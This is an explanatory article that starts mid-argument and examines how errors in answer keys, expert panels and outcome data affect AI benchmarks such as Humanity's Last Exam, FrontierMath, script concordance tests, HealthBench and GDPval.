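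In a later version of their paper, the organisers replied that their own review of a chemistry, biology and health subset had found that specialists disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, a rule they considered closer to FutureHouse's method. They estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public exam.

These percentages measure different things, and none is strictly an error rate. FutureHouse counted conflicts with published papers, but some contributors had drawn on their own experiments, which may be unpublished. The organisers used several reviewers and let authors defend their questions before counting a disagreement. This kept some sound questions from being counted as disputed, for example when one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that others had missed, but it could also let a confident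 author talk reviewers out of a valid objection. Even the organisers' lowest figure means about one answer in seven was disputed.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger revision in February 2026. Outside specialists judged every question, and several models each attempted it eight times. In-house experts then made the final decisions, keeping 668 questions unchanged, repairing 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. After the revision, eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong.

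Zhai and colleagues also recorded faults in the explanations that accompany the answers, so the 1,143 repairs don't mean that 1,143 answers were wrong. The score changes allow a rough estimate of how many questions had a faulty wording or answer. If the whole gain came from those questions, and they gained 30 to 40 points each, they would make up between 18% and 33% of the exam. That is more than the organisers' 15.4%, though the estimate assumes that the two versions cover the same questions.

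Zhai and colleagues found that models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in the original questions, and took this as evidence that their revisions were effective. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the models' answers had helped identify the suspect questions. An answer that several models confidently reject is more likely to attract attention and then to be changed.

### How rejecting easy questions concentrates errors

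Humanity's Last Exam probably had so many disputed answers partly because its organisers kept only questions that models failed. This filter could select questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answered one correctly would be marked wrong.

Suppose writers submit 2,000 draft questions, of which 100 (5%) have wrong answer keys, and the organisers keep only the questions that a model fails. The model answers 80% of the 1,900 sound questions correctly, so it fails 380. It matches the wrong key on 5% of the faulty questions, so it is marked wrong on the other 95. The organisers therefore keep 475 questions, of which 95 (20%) have wrong keys, four times the share among the drafts.

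In general, if a share e of the drafts have wrong keys, and the model is right on a share a of the sound questions and matches a share m of the wrong keys:

share of wrong keys after filtering = e(1 − m) / [ e(1 − m) + (1 − e)(1 − a) ]

A better model makes a worse exam:

| Model's accuracy on sound questions | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Faulty share of the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
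| 0% | 1,900 | 95 | 5% |
| 50% | 950 | 95 | 9% |
| 80% | 380 | 95 | 20% |
| 95% | 95 | 95 | 50% |

About 13,000 of the 70,000 attempts to write a question for Humanity's Last Exam, or 19%, produced questions that the models failed and that went on to reviewers. If only 3% of the attempts had wrong answer keys, and the models' answers matched few of those keys, about 15% of the questions sent to reviewers would have been faulty. This is only an illustration, because writers could try several versions of one question, and the reviewers later rejected most of the 13,000. Retrying may also have raised the share of faulty questions, since a writer who keeps changing a question until every model fails, hoping to win a prize, can easily end up with an ambiguous one. FutureHouse blamed the incentives for the errors it found.

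A full check after the filter would remove most of the questions with wrong keys. In the example, suppose a specialist solves each of the 475 surviving questions without seeing the key, and the organisers keep only those where the specialist's answer matches it. If the specialist gets 80% of the sound questions right and matches 5% of the wrong keys, 304 sound questions and about five faulty ones remain, so the error rate falls below 2%. The five-minute rule let reviewers skip this check on the questions that needed it most. GPQA, by contrast, selected questions for its diamond subset because specialists agreed with the key.

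Truong and colleagues mention two sets of language questions from 2019 whose makers used a related technique called adversarial filtering. As models improve, test makers have more reason to filter this way, because an exam that current models can already pass is of little use.

### The revision of FrontierMath

FrontierMath, run by the research group Epoch AI, consists of original mathematics problems. Most would take a researcher in the field several hours, and some would take several days. The first version had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 exceptionally difficult ones in Tier 4. Mathematicians reviewed the problems without knowing who had written them. According to systems-analysis.ru, a second review of 35 problems found two wrong answers and six missing assumptions, which suggested early on that errors might be common.

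Models have exposed some errors in expert-written questions. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch AI fixed two Tier 4 problems in January 2026, one of which its marking program had graded wrongly. It also fixed a public sample problem whose wording did not match its author's intent. Several models had correctly answered the question as written, giving 281718171540. Several models are unlikely to agree by chance on a twelve-digit number that isn't in the answer key, although they could all have misread the problem in the same way.

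In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI thought that most of the flags were valid, and people then checked the problems thoroughly. The corrected version came out on June 12, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists the changes:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
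|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of 350 FrontierMath problems, or 42%. Scores then rose for all models while the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The old scores had therefore been a fair guide to which model was better, but they understated how many of the problems a model could solve.

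The revision makes it hard to say how fast models improved. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31.3% on the old Tier 4 in December 2025. Digital Applied (2026) reported about 88% for Claude Fable 5 on the new version in June. The increase reflects both a better model and a better exam. If a perfect model had lost the mark on every faulty question in the old Tier 4, it would have scored only 62%.

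In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Two of the 43 problems are public and don't count towards the score, so 97.6% is 40 out of 41. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

Two things could have inflated this score. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the old version, with solutions. Unless OpenAI has since received more, at least 13 of the 41 problems were new to it, and Astra must have solved at least 12 of those. Access to the solutions could still account for as many as 28 of the 40 problems Astra solved. AI also helped to find the errors, so the new answer keys might favour similar models. This could not explain most of the score,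 because Epoch AI corrected only 12 of the 43 problems, and Astra's answers to the rest matched ones that mathematicians had written before the review.

The high score is also some evidence that the revised keys are right. Many of the answers are long numbers or formulas, so a model that works out the problem is very unlikely to match a wrong key by accident. This reasoning would not apply to keys that a related model had supplied or that OpenAI could have trained on.

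### Flagging questions by who gets them wrong

Checking every question by hand costs too much for most exams. Truong and colleagues, who work at Stanford, look for suspect questions in the pattern of models' right and wrong answers. They start from the common practice of summing up a model in a single total score. If that total contains everything worth knowing about the model's ability, the chance of a correct answer must follow a formula called the Rasch model:

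chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(model's ability − question's difficulty))

Under this formula, a more able model has a better chance on every question, so models that get one question right should tend to get the others right too. If the better models tend to fail a question that weaker models pass, the question may be flawed. Truong and colleagues compute how strongly each question correlates with the rest and send the lowest-ranked ones to experts.

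They tried this on nine exams, with 40 to 91 models per exam. Experts inspected the 50 most suspicious questions in each exam and confirmed faults in up to 42 of them (84%). In a Thai exam, scanning software had misread the numeral seven as a three, which removed the correct option. In GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the marking program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

A small share of faulty questions can change a ranking when scores are close. Truong and colleagues report that about 5% of GSM8K's questions were invalid, citing an earlier revision by another team. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on the original questions and second from the top on the revised ones. If the leading models all solve 97% to 99% of the valid questions, their scores on those differ by at most two percentage points, and the invalid questions can easily shift scores by more than that. Lang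 and Smith predicted in 1993 that faulty chess positions would begin to matter as programs approached full marks.

The 84% figure measures how often a flag was right on one exam, not how many faults the method missed. On GSM8K the method found some faulty questions quickly and then slowed down, and each version of the statistic missed different ones. If all the models give the same wrong answer as the key, the question looks easy rather than faulty. If they all reject a wrong key, they are all marked wrong, and there is no pattern to analyse. Humanity's Last Exam was full of questions that no model got right when it came out, because its organisers had selected questions that the models failed.

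The method can also flag valid questions. Models may have more than one kind of ability, so one that is excellent at mathematics may know little about Thai customs. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that questions on unusual skills can correlate negatively with the others. Their method needs a varied group of models, preferably 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations, but many models learn from similar data and make similar mistakes.

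They also asked OpenAI's o1 model to review the first 100 GSM8K questions before a person did. About 30 were invalid, nearly all because of the marking program, and o1's verdicts were 98% precise. This is promising for finding simple faults, but o1 could easily solve school arithmetic. A model reviewing research-level questions would have to judge answers it might not be able to work out itself.

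It is unclear whether anyone will use such methods regularly. In Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), Sanmi Koyejo, one of the researchers, calls exam makers' reaction "mixed". Most agree that they need more reliable measurements but hesitate to commit to continual upkeep.

### Letting models challenge the key

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes an exam for programs that check facts in long research reports written by AI. Each question is a sentence from a report, and the program must decide whether the scientific literature supports it, contradicts it or leaves the matter open. The programs being tested could dispute the exam's answers.

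The researchers first measured how well people check reports. Specialists with PhD-level training in fields such as public health and control theory checked reports on topics they had published on. A quarter of the sentences were hidden tests with known answers. The specialists knew their full pay depended on such tests but got only 60.8% of them right.

Huang and colleagues then used a procedure they call audit-then-score:

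1. A program takes the exam, whose key holds an answer and a written reason for each question.
2. Wherever it disagrees with the key, it submits its own answer with evidence.
3. An auditor, usually a human expert, compares the two arguments and changes the key if the program's is stronger.
4. The program receives its score on the revised key.
5. The next program starts from that revised key.

After four rounds with increasingly capable programs, the specialists' accuracy on the hidden tests reached 90.9%. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* attributes the gain to the change of task, since an auditor compares two specific arguments, while someone starting from scratch must also find the evidence.

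The explanation is plausible, but the hidden tests make the improvement hard to interpret. Four in five of the test sentences were false or unsupported, mostly because Huang and colleagues had planted errors in real sentences. Someone who rejected every sentence would have scored 80%, as long as any verdict other than "supported" counted as a rejection. The specialists' first score of 60.8% therefore shows that they trusted the reports too much, and much of the later gain may come from programs pointing out planted errors. It is less clear how well the auditors would do on the subtler mistakes that AI systems make by themselves.

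The main objection to audit-then-score is that it favours the program that does the challenging, even if the auditor never makes a mistake. Suppose an exam of 1,000 yes/no questions has 100 wrong keys. Programs A and B are equally good, each gives the true answer to 80 of those 100 questions, and their errors are independent. Only A gets to challenge the key:

- A disputes the 80 wrong keys on which it is right, and the auditor corrects them all. On the other 20, A made the same mistake as the key, so nobody notices. A now gets full marks on all 100 questions.
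- B is right on 64 of the 80 corrected questions. On the 20 uncorrected ones it gets the mark only when it makes the same mistake as the key, which happens four times. B's total is 68.

A now scores 3.2 percentage points higher on the exam than an equally good program. With a complete correction, each would have received 80 marks on these questions. The bias would be larger if the auditor sometimes accepted a persuasive but wrong argument, because the key would then also include some of A's mistakes.

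This objection applies to Huang and colleagues' own results. Their fact-checking program, DeepFact-Eval, scored 83.4% on the finished exam, compared with 69.1% for an earlier research agent and 58.5% for the best traditional fact-checker. The programs that take the exam also help revise it, which could explain part of that lead, but the gap is probably too wide for it to explain all of it.

Exam makers can reduce the bias by letting several unrelated programs challenge the key before scoring any of them. In the example, if B could also challenge the key, the auditor would correct 96 of its 100 wrong answers, and the two programs would again score equally. Auditors can also check a random sample of undisputed questions, which is the only way to find mistakes that the key and all the programs share. Huang and colleagues publish the reasons behind each answer and keep every version of the key,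 so outsiders can at least see which changes a model prompted.

### Exams without an answer key

Marro and colleagues, based mainly at Oxford, expect that people will eventually be unable to write hard enough questions or verify the answers. They propose critique-resilient benchmarking, a kind of exam that doesn't need a trusted answer key. An answer counts as correct if no opponent can show a specific mistake in it. Someone who can't verify a 50-page proof may still be able to confirm that one step is wrong when a critic points to it.

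The models write the exam for each other:

1. One model writes a question and its own answer.
2. A second model may object that the answer is wrong or the question is badly posed. If the objection succeeds, the question is dropped.
3. Otherwise the second model answers the question.
4. The question's author accepts this answer or points out an error in it.
5. If they disagree, other models judge the alleged error. If those models are not unanimous, people decide.

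Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models and 44 areas of mathematics, which required 352 questions. They estimated each model's strength with a formula like the Rasch model, except that a question's difficulty depends partly on which model wrote it. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with the models' results on three mathematics competitions.

That correlation is encouraging but not a demanding test, because the eight models ranged from GPT-3.5, released in 2022, to leading models of late 2025. Almost any sensible mathematics exam would rank the newest ones higher. The four strongest models clustered at the top, and the main purpose of a new exam is to separate models like these.

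The human part of the procedure took about 90 hours, and the people involved had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science. They could use language models to help them understand the problems, so their verdicts were not a fully independent check. To test whether weaker judges could oversee stronger models, Marro and colleagues had each model rule on the same disputes. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human verdicts 93.4% of the time, although it had written valid questions in only eight of the 44 areas. DeepSeek's much stronger model agreed 86.9% of the time. These percentages fit a sample of 61 disputes, which would make the difference only four cases, too few to show that the weaker model was the better judge.

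An answer that survives criticism may still be wrong. If the author of a question and the model answering it share a misconception, neither will object to the answer, so it won't reach the judges. If the judging models share a misconception, they will agree on the wrong verdict, and no person reviews unanimous verdicts. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that better critics may later find errors that today's critics miss. They tested the method only on mathematics, where a counterexample can settle a dispute, and they caution against using it for subjects such as ethics or policy analysis, where people disagree about what counts as a mistake.

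## Medical tests scored by panels of doctors

The script concordance test, a decades-old exam for medical students and doctors, is meant for uncertain cases, in which good doctors may disagree. Its questions have no single correct answer. A panel of doctors takes the test first, and an examinee's mark on each question depends on how many panellists gave the same answer as the examinee.

### Credit in proportion to votes

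Each question describes a patient, proposes a diagnosis or treatment, and adds one piece of information. The examinee rates how the new information affects the proposal, from −2 to +2. In *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018) give the example of a 63-year-old woman with left-sided weakness. The doctor suspects a stroke, then learns that she uses a vaginal oestrogen cream daily. An answer of −2 means that a stroke is now ruled out or almost ruled out, −1 that it is less likely, 0 that the cream makes no difference, +1 that a stroke is more likely, and +2 that it is certain or almost certain.

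The marking rule is:

credit = votes for the examinee's answer / votes for the most popular answer

Suppose a panel of 15 doctors splits nine, four and two:

| Answer | Votes | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 9 | 1 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.44 |
| +2 | 2 | 0.22 |
| −1 or −2 | 0 | 0 |

In *Script Concordance Tests* (2008), a guide to writing these exams, Fournier, Demeester and Charlin infer that an examinee who agrees closely with the panel is making the best use of the information. The scoring rule doesn't guarantee this, because if the panel split evenly between −1, 0 and +1, all three answers would earn full credit, although at most one can be right.

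Under this rule, a typical panellist also scores well below full marks. Another doctor whose answers followed this panel's distribution, with a 9 in 15 chance of choosing +1, would average a credit of 0.75. An examinee who always picks the most popular answer gets 1, so a program can raise its score by predicting that answer, as it could with the chest X-rays.

### Language models take the test

Liam McCoy and colleagues gave script concordance tests to language models in a 2025 study in the journal NEJM AI. The abstract of an earlier version, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, describes 750 questions from ten sets covering several specialties and countries. Nine of the sets had never been released, so the models had probably not seen them in training. The researchers compared the models' results with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors training in a specialty)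 and 300 attending physicians, who have finished that training.

The published study tested ten models. PcMed Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* gives these scores:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

The models, all now old, did as well as or better than the students on several of the sets, but worse than senior residents and attending physicians. They also did much worse than they usually do on multiple-choice medical exams.

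McCoy and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to overconfidence. The models chose −2 and +2 too often, and too rarely chose 0, which means the new information changes nothing. The marking rule penalizes this heavily. In the example above, a model that answers +2 has the direction right but earns half as much as one that answers 0. Doctors tend to avoid the ends of the scale. Extreme answers made up 18% to 32% of the total on the panels for three tests that Lubarsky and colleagues examined.

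Overconfidence is a plausible explanation, but the scores can't confirm it. A model might interpret "almost certain" more loosely than doctors do, or it might be right that a finding is stronger evidence than the panel thinks. The scale is also confusing because its ends describe how sure the doctor is after the new information, while the middle three answers describe how much the information changed. A doctor who was already almost certain of a stroke and then learned something irrelevant could defend either 0 or +2. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review of specialist exams in German-speaking countries, mentions that the five-point scale can cause misunderstandings and wrong assessments by the panels themselves.

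OpenAI's o1-preview, which was built to reason at length before answering, usually beats GPT-4o on medical tests, but here it scored more than five points lower. PcMed Project suggests that training a model to reason step by step may make it less flexible in uncertain situations, yet o3, which OpenAI trained in the same way, came first. o1-preview's low score could reflect worse judgement or just different judgement, since the Go networks showed that a stronger player can agree with experts less often.

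In principle, patient records could settle many of these questions. For example, to test whether using oestrogen cream makes a stroke more likely in a woman with sudden weakness, a researcher with records of enough similar patients could compare the proportion who had had a stroke among those who used the cream and those who didn't. Nobody could do this for all 750 questions, but checking even a few dozen would help to show whether the models or the panels were closer to the truth.

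### The examinee who always answers zero

Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, concluded that scoring the test by the panel's votes could not be recommended. Among other arguments, they reanalysed an earlier exam and showed that someone who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most of the people who took it.

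Lubarsky and colleagues, who had studied the test for years, replied that this exam was a poor example because its panel had only eight members. Earlier research had recommended at least 15 for important exams and found that scores became much less reliable with fewer than ten. They therefore repeated the calculation on three exams with panels of 42, 16 and 21:

| Exam | Always 0 | Random answers | Students | Residents |
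|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 52.2 | 35.8 | 51.6 | 71.2 |
| Neurology | 53.2 | 35.9 | 63.6 | 70.3 |
| General surgery | 51.7 | 42.6 | | 68.1 |

With the larger panels, an examinee who always answered 0 no longer beat most of the others. But they would still have matched the average student in radiation oncology without reading the questions, and they would have passed two of the three exams under a common pass mark of two standard deviations below the average. Lubarsky and colleagues found no sign that real examinees answered this way, but they accepted that the flaw was a significant threat to the test's validity.

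Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview's 52.1% is close to what the all-zero strategy scored on these three exams. The comparison is loose because the questions were different, but a score of 52% doesn't mean half of a doctor's reasoning ability, since answering zero to every question without reading it can score about as high.

Test writers can make answering 0 to every question less effective by removing questions where 0 was the panel's most popular answer. When Lubarsky and colleagues cut these from 22 to six on the radiation oncology exam, the all-zero score fell from 52 to 34, while the average score of real examinees fell only from 62 to 52. But the exam then hardly tests whether a doctor can recognise irrelevant information, which is one of its main purposes and apparently what the language models did badly.

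Lineberry and colleagues recommended a scale with three answers instead of five. That would remove the penalty for exaggerating, and the models' scores might change considerably if +1 and +2 counted as the same answer. But it would also help guessers. On the three exams, random answers earned 44 to 54 points on a three-point scale and 36 to 43 on a five-point scale.

### What experience does to the score

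Defenders of the test point out that scores rise with training. In *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, 13 general practitioners averaged 70.4, compared with 64.9 for 105 students, and fourth-year students averaged 68.9, compared with 64.0 for third-year students. This is good evidence that the test measures something doctors learn, but weaker evidence that they learn to judge correctly, because students who pick up their teachers' habits, good or bad, will also come to answer more like a panel of those teachers.

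Scores also depend on who is on the panel. *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students* describes a 30-question exam taken by 985 French students. The researchers scored the same answers against three panels of 20. The median score was 69.1 with a panel of residents, 67.1 with less experienced physicians and 65.4 with experienced ones. With panels of ten, the gap between scores from the resident and experienced physician panels grew to almost six points, about as large as the gap between the general practitioners and the students.

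The students may have thought more like residents than like senior doctors. But the residents may also have disagreed with each other more, which would raise the students' scores because a divided panel gives more partial credit. If the panel in the earlier example had voted 13, one and one, the answer 0 would have earned 0.08 instead of 0.44. Scores from different panels are therefore hard to compare even when the questions are identical.

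Educators still use the test, and some are clear about what it measures. *Pain Management in Older Adults* uses a key from 13 geriatricians and describes its scores as agreement with pooled expert opinion rather than with an external standard.

### Real emergency cases

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test built from the records of emergency patients at a large academic hospital. Each of its 194 cases has three to five possible diagnoses. After each new finding, the examinee scores its effect on each diagnosis from −2 to +2 and ranks the diagnoses again. To make the answer key, two emergency physicians answered separately and a third settled their disagreements.

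The two physicians gave exactly the same score only 52.6% of the time. Mehandru and colleagues cite a *Science* study in which two physicians grading lists of possible diagnoses agreed exactly in 54% of cases, so the low figure isn't unique to their test. Many of the disagreements must have been small, because the physicians' final rankings of the diagnoses correlated at 0.77.

The best of eight models, GPT-5.2, produced final rankings that correlated with the key at 0.63. The researchers' standard was that a model should agree with physicians at least as well as physicians agree with each other, and the models fell short of it. GPT-5.2 Thinking, a version that reasons for longer, put the right diagnosis first in 70% of cases, and in 88% when the researchers also showed it the physicians' written reasons for the current step and each earlier one.

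Mehandru and colleagues suggest that the models may lack a way of organising evidence more than they lack medical knowledge. The experiment can't establish this, because some of the reasons gave away part of the answer. One was that a finding made pulmonary embolism "the least likely diagnosis". The researchers acknowledge that the reasons may have worked partly by pointing the model to the right diagnosis.

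### HealthBench

Panels can also judge open-ended answers. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, consists of 5,000 health conversations, and *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, listing what a good reply should include and avoid. Each criterion carries points, and a reply loses points for harmful content. A language model then checks each reply against the rubric.

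A smaller version, HealthBench Consensus, uses 34 especially important criteria, each applied to a conversation only if several physicians agreed that it belonged there. This guards against one physician's odd preference, but not against mistakes that physicians share. Another version, HealthBench Hard, contains 1,000 conversations that models do badly on. Mehandru and colleagues cite a top score of 32% on it. Choosing conversations this way can also raise the share of faulty criteria, as it raised the share of faulty questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

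OpenAI also asked physicians to write replies. Without help from AI, they scored lower than the leading models. When they started from model replies, they could improve on those from September 2024 models but not on those from the newest models in April 2025. The models had therefore matched or passed physicians by a standard that physicians wrote. Some of the difference may come from length, since a longer reply can meet more criteria, and a doctor in a real conversation may leave things out because there will be a chance to ask another question. The comparison also doesn't show which replies would have left patients healthier.

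An average score can hide dangerous replies. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* notes that leading models doubled their average on HealthBench within a year, but their worst-case scores were still about a third lower and they remained unreliable in emergencies.

### How well doctors agree on marking

Even with a rubric, someone must judge whether a reply meets it. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians marked the answers of five language models to 200 clinical questions as correct or not. Pairs of physicians agreed on 84% of the answers on average. However, markers can often agree by chance when most answers are wrong. The physicians accepted only 13.6% of the answers from one small model, Gemma 3 4B, and two markers who each accepted that share at random would agree 76% of the time.

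Researchers correct for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The physicians averaged 0.61, which is clearly better than chance, but they still differed on about one answer in six.

Test makers increasingly use language models to mark answers because physicians are expensive. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 30 medical tests, including HealthBench, and replaced HealthBench's original marker, GPT-4.1, with the cheaper and faster GPT-5 mini. On tests that supply a reference answer, they noticed that some new models have enough medical knowledge to correct a poor reference answer, and they regard this as both a benefit and a problem. If the marker is right, it corrects an error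 in the answer key. But the score then measures agreement with the marker, and someone who sees only the score can't tell where the marker overruled the doctors.

Using several AI graders is not much more reliable than using one if they are all lenient in the same way. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four models from different companies with two clinicians. All four models judged the same 31 replies appropriate. The stricter clinician judged 74% of those replies appropriate, and the other 84%. The models may have been too lenient, or the stricter clinician too strict. Adding more models or clinicians wouldn't settle this, but finding out what happened to patients might.

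### A model trained on patients' pain

Developers usually train programs that read medical images on doctors' labels, then test them against more of those labels. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* argues that this limits the programs to current doctors' performance, and recommends predicting outcomes that matter to patients instead, such as death or reported pain.

The main example in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* is a 2021 study of knee X-rays by Pierson and colleagues. Radiologists grade an X-ray for osteoarthritis by looking for known signs of damage, but patients with the same grade can report very different amounts of pain. Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the pain score that patients reported for each knee. They trained it on 25,049 observations from 2,877 people and checked the results on 11,320 observations from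 another 1,295 people.

The network predicted pain 61% better than the standard measures, according to *Assessing Pain Research*. The network had therefore found signs in the images that the grade leaves out. If the researchers had scored it by agreement with the radiologists, a high pain prediction for a knee with a mild grade would have counted as a mistake, even if the patient was in severe pain.

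The missing signs also helped explain racial differences in pain. Earlier work had found a gap in average pain between racial groups that remained after allowing for the X-ray grade. The network's predictions accounted for about five times as much of the racial gap in pain as the grade did. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* says that the model eliminated the disparities in X-ray assessment, but the five-fold figure doesn't show that. If the grade accounted for a tenth of the gap, for example, the network would account for only about half.

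Despite these results, the radiologists may have read the X-rays accurately. They were grading visible joint damage, which doesn't fully explain why a knee hurts. Patients' reports of pain have weaknesses too, since painkillers lower them and people use the same scale differently, but a radiologist's opinion can't replace them as a measure of how much pain someone feels.

### Cancers that came to light later

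Breast screening has a more objective outcome, because a laboratory can confirm a cancer by examining tissue. A Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* describes the AI-supported procedure. The program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

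The evidence arrived in stages. In the first 80,033 women, radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in ordinary screening, as *Augmentation or erosion?* reports. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and both groups had a false-positive rate of 1.5%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the later results:

- Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in ordinary screening, an increase of 29%.
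- They had 44% less reading to do.
- Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, while specificity, the share of healthy women it cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.
- The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, which are cancers that cause symptoms after a clear screening result and before the next appointment.

The fall in interval cancers matters because a screening programme can find more cancers without preventing later ones. But the fall was not statistically significant, and the trial was designed to test whether AI support was no worse than ordinary reading, so it hasn't shown that AI prevents interval cancers.

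Random assignment makes these results unusually useful. Two large random groups should start with nearly the same number of hidden cancers, so nobody has to know which of the women with clear results had one. But the trial compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't, so it doesn't show that the program reads mammograms better than a radiologist.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google program on 115,973 old mammograms from Britain's National Health Service and checked its results against cancers found over the next 39 months. The program had flagged 54% of those cancers, compared with 44% for the first radiologist to read each mammogram. It also raised false alarms for slightly more healthy women, 5.7% compared with 4.8% for the radiologists.

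If the first reader's verdicts had been the standard for correct answers, every extra cancer the program found would have counted as an error. The program also flagged a quarter of the interval cancers, which the ordinary screening process had missed. When the researchers tried it at 12 working clinics, its good results on past outcomes didn't carry over automatically, because the new images differed enough from the old ones to require a new threshold for raising an alarm.

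### How outcomes can mislead

According to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, about 30% of cancers in screened women are interval cancers. Some are visible but missed, some grow quickly after the appointment, and some can't be seen on a mammogram. Counting all of them as reader errors therefore blames readers for missing tumours that may not have been there. In Norwegian data, a newer version of the kind of program used in MASAI gave its highest risk score to 44.5% of interval cancers, but a high score doesn't prove that a tumour was visible.

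Other cancers are missing from the answer key because doctors take tissue mainly from women whom the radiologists call back. Suppose a radiologist and a program each flag 30 women, 20 of them the same. In a study of old mammograms, the radiologist's 30 women had further tests at the time, but the ten women whom only the program flagged had none. If three of those ten had an undetected cancer, the key lists them as healthy, and the program's three correct flags count as false alarms. A long follow-up reduces this bias. The British study's 39 months are long enough to include the next routine screening, since screenings are three years apart.

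Confirmed cancers can also be a misleading benchmark, because some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* presents it as reassuring that most of the extra cancers in MASAI were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them helped. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a slow-growing cancer can also be small and confined to the breast. A clear fall in interval cancers would be stronger evidence, and a fall in deaths would be stronger still, but would take many more years to measure.

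Treatment can also make correct warnings look wrong. Suppose a doctor correctly identifies 100 patients as high-risk, and 80 of them would deteriorate without treatment. If treatment saves 60 of those 80, only 20 deteriorate. The doctor then seems wrong about 80 of the 100 patients if judged only by outcomes, and a program that called all 100 low-risk seems more accurate. Conversely, the physician who spread typhoid while predicting it made those predictions come true.

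A trial can avoid this by assigning treatments at random, but only for groups, because each patient gets one course of treatment and nobody can observe how the same patient would have done on another. Many decisions have never been tested in a trial, and for those a panel's opinion may be the best available standard.

Outcomes also can't settle a disagreement about what to aim for. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) asked physicians and language models to make medical decisions that involve a conflict of values. In the typical case, the physicians were about as divided as a 72–28 vote, and even a complete record of what happened to each patient would not show whether the majority or the minority had the right priorities. Most models gave the same answer nearly every time the researchers repeated a question, and the occasional variation in their answers had no visible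 connection to how divided the physicians were.

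## Professional work judged by experts or timed against them

No test can confirm that a market analysis or a set of slides is good in the way a laboratory test can confirm a cancer. Employers usually have experienced people judge such work, and many tests of AI models do the same. Other tests give professionals and models the same job and compare their scores or times. Test makers use both methods to say whether a model has reached "expert level", but they rarely mean the same thing by the term.

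### Human and model work side by side

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe OpenAI's test of office work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the occupations that account for the most wages among those done mostly on a computer. The test works like this:

1. A professional with at least four years' experience, and 14 on average, writes a request based on real work. The professional attaches any files needed and supplies a finished piece of work, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck.
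2. Other experts review the task, about five times on average, and the writer revises it.
3. A model receives the same request and files and produces its own version.
4. Another expert in the same occupation ranks the versions without being told who made them.

The published results cover 220 of the tasks, which took professionals nearly seven hours on average. The best model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of the comparisons. OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, an internal follow-up with longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on GDPval v2 than GPT-6 Astra. Because that figure compares two models, it doesn't show how often experts would now prefer a model's work to a person's.

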